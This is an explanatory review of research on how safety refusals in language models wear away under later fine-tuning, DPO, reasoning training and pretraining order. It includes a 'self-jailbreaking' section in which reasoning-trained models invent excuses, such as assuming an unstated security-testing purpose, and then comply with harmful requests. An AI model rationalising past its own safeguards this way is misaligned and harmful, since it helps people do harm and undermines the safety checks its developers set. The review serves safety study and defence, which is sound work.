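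They trained a model to respond to harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence to see what it learns from such strings. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, including for requests it hadn't seen. The model could evidently learn to attach a fixed string to harmful requests whether or not the string was related to harm. Before training, the fixed refusal produced gradients about eight times as large as those from refusals written for each request, so it pushed the model's output much harder. A large gradient doesn't prove that the result will be fragile, though, and the researchers acknowledge that length could account for some of the difference.

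The main experiment tested how well refusals lasted. Three base models learned by imitation from 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The harmful ones came with stock refusals, a chat model's usual replies, or explanations of why the request was harmful. The models then trained on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the share of harmful answers to a separate set of harmful requests:

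| Base model | Refusals in the training data | After safety training | After harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock phrases | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| | Chat model's replies | 46.5% | 63.8% |
| | Explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock phrases | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| | Chat model's replies | 18.3% | 73.2% |
| | Explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock phrases | 41.9% | 79.8% |
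| | Chat model's replies | 37.7% | 68.7% |
| | Explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Models trained on explanations were the safest at both stages. The Qwen model trained on explanations still lost more percentage points (29.9) than the one trained on stock phrases (25.6), again because it gave more safe answers at first. Models trained on stock phrases lost 50% to 82% of their initial safe answers, while those trained on explanations lost 39% to 67%. Explanations made refusals last somewhat longer, but every model still ended up giving harmful answers to most of the requests.

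All nine models learned by imitation, so the differences come from the text they imitated. This is also the closest available evidence on whether a refusal lasts longer when the model learns reasons for it. But the explanations were in the visible answer, not in a chain of thought before it, and they were also longer and more varied than the stock phrases.

Zhang and colleagues measured how natural the refusals were by their perplexity under the original model:

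perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 30 equally likely tokens. For the Mistral version trained on stock phrases it was 30.0, and for the one trained on explanations 2.8. Lower perplexity went with smaller losses of safety within each base model (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67), but the correlation fell to 0.28 when they combined all the results. Naturalness therefore seems to be only one of several factors.

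They also trained the models to recover from a harmful opening, which makes refusals less shallow. For models taught to refuse with stock phrases, this made little difference after the harmless training. The final rates of harmful answers were 76%, 85% and 82% with recovery training, compared with 75%, 87% and 80% without it. Models taught to refuse with explanations ended up less safe with recovery training than without it. Resistance to forced openings is evidently a different property from resistance to later training.

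Better-chosen training pairs helped much less with DPO than with imitation. Favouring answers that were safe, informative and written by the model itself reduced the final share of harmful answers by only two to four percentage points. Refusals could be lost even after a near-perfect safety score. After DPO on standard pairs, one Mistral chat model gave harmful answers to just 0.06% of requests, but after the harmless training it gave them to 75.4%.

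### Safety text at the end of pretraining

Models that learn to refuse from the same examples can still lose different amounts of that refusal in later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* compares six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model, each given a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six then learned to refuse by imitating the same examples.

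At that point, the web model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety model 88.2%. Further training on the same data reduced refusals more in the web model. DPO on the AI-rated pairs lowered the web model's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety model's by 24.0. With the smaller set of user votes, the rates fell by 9.1 and 6.8 points. The drops differed most after reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors, at 16.9 points for the web model and 6.1 for the safety model, though both learned the mathematics equally well.

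The safety text had to come last to give this protection. The researchers trained two models on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. The one trained on the safety text last lost an average of about 21 points under DPO, and the other lost about 36. Exposure to refusal phrases doesn't seem to explain this, because another copy trained on texts about how AI models should behave gained little protection, even though those texts contained more refusal phrases than the safety text. This fits the results on explanations, where text about why something is harmful also helped more than stock refusals.

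The benefit may not carry over to large models with much longer pretraining. With 49 billion tokens of earlier pretraining, the safety text reduced the loss by about 9 points before the researchers removed overlapping test questions. The reduction was 3 points with 504 billion tokens and about 0.5 with 4 trillion. The safety model also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier that checked the answers for harm found at most a weak difference between the two models. The safety text therefore mainly preserved the habit of refusing, not the ability to tell which requests are harmful.

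Still, neither the training method nor a refusal test would have distinguished these two models. Finding out how long a model's refusals will last requires training it further and measuring the refusals again.

### Self-jailbreaking

Training a model to reason can also weaken its refusals. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, nine open models trained on harmless reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and programming, often generated reasons to comply with plain harmful requests and then complied. For example, one model wrote that stealing customers' card details is a serious crime, but answered after adding that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, a purpose the request had not mentioned.

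The models complied with fewer than 5% of the StrongREJECT requests before the reasoning training and 60% to 95% afterwards. Some had learned to reason by imitation, some by reinforcement learning and some by both, so neither method prevented the loss of refusals. The training examples for the s1.1 family of models covered only about 1,000 problems and contained none of the common excuses, such as phrases about fiction or education.

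The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked three of the models directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

To test the effect of the excuses themselves, the researchers paused s1.1-7B's reasoning at each sentence that made an excuse and had the model rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. The original sentences raised the model's internal signal for compliance by 3.1 and lowered its signal for harm by 2.9, while the rewritten ones changed both by 0.2 or less. Strengthening the harm signal after an excuse restored many refusals. But only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed an excuse, so self-jailbreaking explains only part of the loss of refusals.

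Adding 50 examples from STAR-1, the dataset of reasoning over safety policies, to the 1,000 problems used to train s1.1-7B largely prevented the problem. The new version refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. The examples made the model less likely to act on its excuses but did not eliminate them. In about 37% of its safe answers, the chain of thought still contained an excuse.

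Small amounts of safety data helped in other studies too. In *GR-SAP*, mixing safety examples into the later training at a ratio of 0.1 kept every model safer and usually lowered accuracy on the new task by less than one point. Guo and colleagues used a few safety examples to restore refusals that had already been lost. Zhang and colleagues caution that added safety data doesn't reliably preserve refusals in every model. It also helps only when the person doing the later training wants to keep the refusals.
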